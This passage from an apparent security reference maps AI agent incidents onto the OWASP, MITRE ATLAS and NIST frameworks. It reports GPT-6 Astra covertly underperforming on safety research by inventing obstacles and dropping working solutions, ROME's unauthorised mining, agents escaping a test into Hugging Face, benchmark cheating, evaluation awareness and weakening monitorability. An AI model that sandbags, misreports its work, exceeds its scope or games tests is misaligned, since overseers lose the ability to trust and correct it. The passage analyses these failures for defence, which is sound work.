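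After finding the source, the team changed ROME's training. The OWASP safeguards for excessive agency and rogue agents don't include this step. The team created tasks that gave the agent an opportunity to misbehave, such as a code edit that would go faster if it altered a protected system file. It then produced examples of the agent completing these tasks safely, for further training. This addresses the agent's tendency to misbehave, so the firewall doesn't have to catch every attempt.

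Even this remedy relied heavily on attacks, because the team introduced many of the temptations through hostile prompts, malicious files or tools with misleading descriptions. ROME had started mining without any of these, so an agent could learn to resist them all and still misbehave when nobody was tempting it.

### GPT-6 Astra's unfinished research

In August 2026, OpenAI's staff noticed that GPT-6 Astra got oddly little done when they used it for safety research. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, one researcher had asked Astra to help evaluate whether models sabotage their work. The project made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

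OpenAI's investigation, published in November as *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, describes Astra adding needless prerequisites, abandoning solutions that worked, and reporting obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes the passage.

To test whether the subject of the work made the difference, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. The versions differed only in their variable and function names, comments and documentation, which made one look like AI safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. Graded against a marking scheme it couldn't see, Astra completed about 10% of the items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did essentially as well on both.

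OpenAI then removed different kinds of run from the comparison, to see what accounted for the gap of six percentage points.

| Runs that OpenAI removed | Remaining gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| none | 6 |
| open refusals | 5 |
| also those in which Astra's written reasoning stated an intention to hold back help covertly | 4.7 |
| also those in which its reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

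Removing the runs in which Astra stated a decision to hold back hardly changed the result, so most of the shortfall came from runs where its reasoning stated no such decision. OpenAI also reported that, in real use by its staff, Astra stated a decision to help less without telling the user in 0.25% of safety tasks and 0.11% of capabilities tasks. Because these figures count only stated decisions, the true rates of covert underperformance could easily be much higher.

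The gap nearly disappears when runs with ethical doubts are removed, which suggests that doubt explains it. But doubts probably arise most often in the tasks that look most sensitive, so removing those runs may leave mainly tasks where the framing made little difference anyway. OpenAI treats the link between doubt and the gap as an association. It found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research or hiding its abilities, though it can't exclude motives that never appeared in the reasoning. Marcus Williams of OpenAI suggests more simply that the model finds these tasks dubious but avoids refusing openly. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half, which is consistent with his suggestion.

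OpenAI has some evidence that training caused the gap, which was close to zero at the start of reinforcement learning and grew to six points. In one test, one of the graders used in that training rated quietly reduced help somewhat higher than either an open refusal or the full work. If such scores shaped Astra's behaviour, this would be an unusual form of specification gaming, in which the model learned that seeming to help scored higher than helping or declining. OpenAI has not established that the grader was the cause.

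Astra had the tools it needed but did too little with them, so excessive agency doesn't explain the failure. Removing some of its permissions would only have made it do less, and a sandbox or a kill switch wouldn't have helped the stalled project either.

OWASP's misinformation entry fits one part of the case, the obstacles that Astra invented. A developer who applied the Claim-Check-Act pattern could use separate software to retry any step that Astra reported as impossible. This check would have exposed some of the invented obstacles, but not a working solution that Astra dropped without mentioning it. The rogue agents entry covers all of the behaviour on the wider definition, which includes misaligned agents, but most of its safeguards look for actions that stand out. OpenAI's misalignment monitors failed to flag most of the sessions in which staff had noticed the problem.

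The nearest match in ATLAS is an adversary who instructs an agent not to report what it does, but nobody had given Astra such an instruction. A suitable test could fit under SP 800-53's controls for continuous monitoring (CA-7) or quality metrics (SA-15(1)), but the organisation would have to choose the measure itself. A general measure of coding ability would have shown that Astra was good at programming, and only a comparison between subjects revealed the gap.

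### What permissions can't enforce

The classification below is this reference's own, and OWASP, MITRE and NIST have not endorsed it.

| | Claude's break-ins | ROME's mining and tunnel | Astra's unfinished research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP list for LLM applications | excessive agency | excessive agency; unbounded consumption in part | misinformation, for the invented obstacles |
| OWASP list for agentic applications | rogue agents (wide definition) | rogue agents (wide definition) | rogue agents (wide definition) |
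| MITRE ATLAS | attack techniques, from the victims' side | attack techniques, if the agent counts as the adversary | no match without an adversary |
| NIST SP 800-53 | boundary protection (SC-7); external services (SA-9) | boundary protection (SC-7); system monitoring (SI-4) | continuous monitoring (CA-7) or quality metrics (SA-15(1)), with a suitable test |
| What these would have prevented | any contact with outside systems, if the limit worked | the tunnel, and probably any useful mining | some false reports of obstacles |
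| What they would have missed | the readiness to attack on weak grounds | the tendency that led to the attempts | abandoned solutions and unreported omissions |

On the narrow definition of a rogue agent, the agentic list would probably not cover any of the three.

Access limits do well in the first two columns and badly in the third because a limit sits outside the model and can only block actions that the model attempts. If it works, the company can be certain that no forbidden action gets through, even if it knows nothing about the model. But a limit can't make the model take an action it never attempted. Computer scientists make a similar distinction between safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which require that something good eventually does, and a program that can only block actions can enforce only safety properties.

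Misreporting falls between the two. Sending a report is an action, so software can block it, but reporting is also part of the agent's job. To block only the false reports, the software has to check them against the facts. It can check claims about tool calls against the log, but it usually can't check whether a line of research that the agent described as hopeless would have worked.

Strict permissions can make false excuses more believable. An agent with few permissions will often be telling the truth when it says it wasn't allowed to do something, so its user gets used to hearing this and stops checking. OpenAI found that one of its training datasets made a model much more likely to invent permission restrictions, though it couldn't show that this dataset alone explained Astra's behaviour. A developer could reduce the problem by having the access system notify the user of every real denial.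 The user would then have reason to check any obstacle that Astra reported but the access system didn't.

Work left undone can also cause serious damage without breaching confidentiality, integrity or availability in any way that a security team would record. A research team might give up on a method of supervising models because Astra reported that it couldn't make the method work, and no log would contain an event to investigate.

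### What behavioural evaluation adds

OpenAI's paired tasks, an example of behavioural evaluation, measured work left undone, which none of the access controls could do. They compared the model's performance with what the same model achieved on equivalent tasks.

Evaluation can also detect unwanted actions. After agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task exceeds its intended scope. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time. GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time.

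Astra therefore looks much safer than Sol on that test and worse on the paired research tasks. A company that ran only the scope test would have recorded an improvement and missed the new fault. The two results may be connected. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, finds it difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Training an agent not to overstep could conceivably encourage it to give up too early, though OpenAI has not shown that this happened to Astra.

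GPT-6.1 Astra had roughly the opposite faults. It was better at finishing tasks, but it sometimes carried on without asking for permission or used outside services when that could be unsafe. It was also less reliable at explaining what it had done. OpenAI had aimed to release the model in October but decided against it because of these test results. Customers' own access controls could have contained some of the overstepping, but not releasing the model protects every customer, including those with poor controls.

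Companies that buy models can use published test results to choose between them. In December 2026 the AI safety and security startup Gray Swan launched a tracker of its own tests, one of which measures how often agents exploit loopholes instead of doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest it lists, and 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports much higher rates, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A penetration test wouldn't reveal these differences.

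Gray Swan argues that the cheating rate should be very close to zero, because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. If an agent met fifty a week and cheated independently on each at its measured rate, the chance of at least one instance in a week would be about 33% at a rate of 0.8% (1 − 0.992⁵⁰) and about 88% at a rate of 4.1%. The rates measured in the test may not carry over to ordinary work.

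IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes another benchmark, CheatBench, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety. It ranks Opus 5.5 as the most honest model, with a cheating probability of 11%, and the next model is at 39%. Gray Swan, by contrast, placed four OpenAI models ahead of Opus 5.5 and measured its rate at less than half of CheatBench's figure. The two organisations may have tested different versions of some models, but their scenarios also differ, and a model can be honest in some scenarios and not in others. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's creators, adds that simple instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating, so the rate also depends on the prompt.

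A low cheating rate doesn't guarantee honest reports either. GPT-6.2 Astra came first in Gray Swan's test, but OpenAI found it more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting its work, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI ran five leading models 475 times each, and all five cheated in some runs. More capable models were not more likely to cheat, and AISI attributes the differences between models to training and alignment. This suggests that developers can't wait for better models to solve the problem. AISI doesn't think the models were trying to deceive anyone. Still, when the testers asked, the models both named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time, so asking an agent whether it cheated is a poor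 substitute for checking. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the automatic monitor it used to find cheating may have missed some cases.

Evaluations need ordinary security too. Claude's break-ins, the Hugging Face incident and Mythos 5's attempted attack all happened during tests. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic has since hardened its test environments and paused many evaluations that give models internet access. Before a company tests an agent for dangerous tendencies, it should put the network limits in place, in case the agent has those tendencies.

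### When the model suspects a test

A behavioural evaluation is informative only if the model behaves roughly the same in the test as in real use, which is becoming harder to assume. In results that accompany AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The figure for the earlier Mythos Preview was about 29%, though in a different set of tests.

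A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, and it might behave well for the same reasons whether or not it suspects a test. This is difficult to check at a rate of 96%. In a thousand runs, only about forty would be free of the suspicion, and those are probably unusual in other ways, so comparing them with the rest wouldn't show much about its effect. A model may also suspect a test without writing it down. Transformer, an AI news site, reports that Apollo Research, which tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, concluded that the model's awareness of being tested made Apollo's results less valuable.

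Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They found that Mythos 5's reasons for believing it was in a simulation were often invalid, which supports the recommendation.

Monitoring agents as they work is less artificial than testing them, and many developers now have one language model review another's actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. OpenAI safety researcher Tomek Korbak told Transformer that being able to monitor a model's written reasoning is central to OpenAI's approach to misalignment and currently has no good substitute. Astra's unfinished research illustrates the difficulty,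 because in most of those sessions the reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform.

Developers therefore have to combine incomplete evidence from tests, monitoring and access limits. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, attempts this for its own models. It argues that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely and, separately, that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment. It treats sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, as a separate threat. It also acknowledges that models may be aware of evaluations more often than Anthropic believes. None of the three security frameworks calls for an argument of this kind.

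METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed that report's section on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but METR states that nothing was redacted and that the conclusions didn't change.

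METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. Its main reason was that the models' capabilities were still limited, not that the safeguards or alignment training were good enough. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The low estimate therefore doesn't automatically apply to a more capable model, even one that runs behind the same safeguards and passes the same tests.
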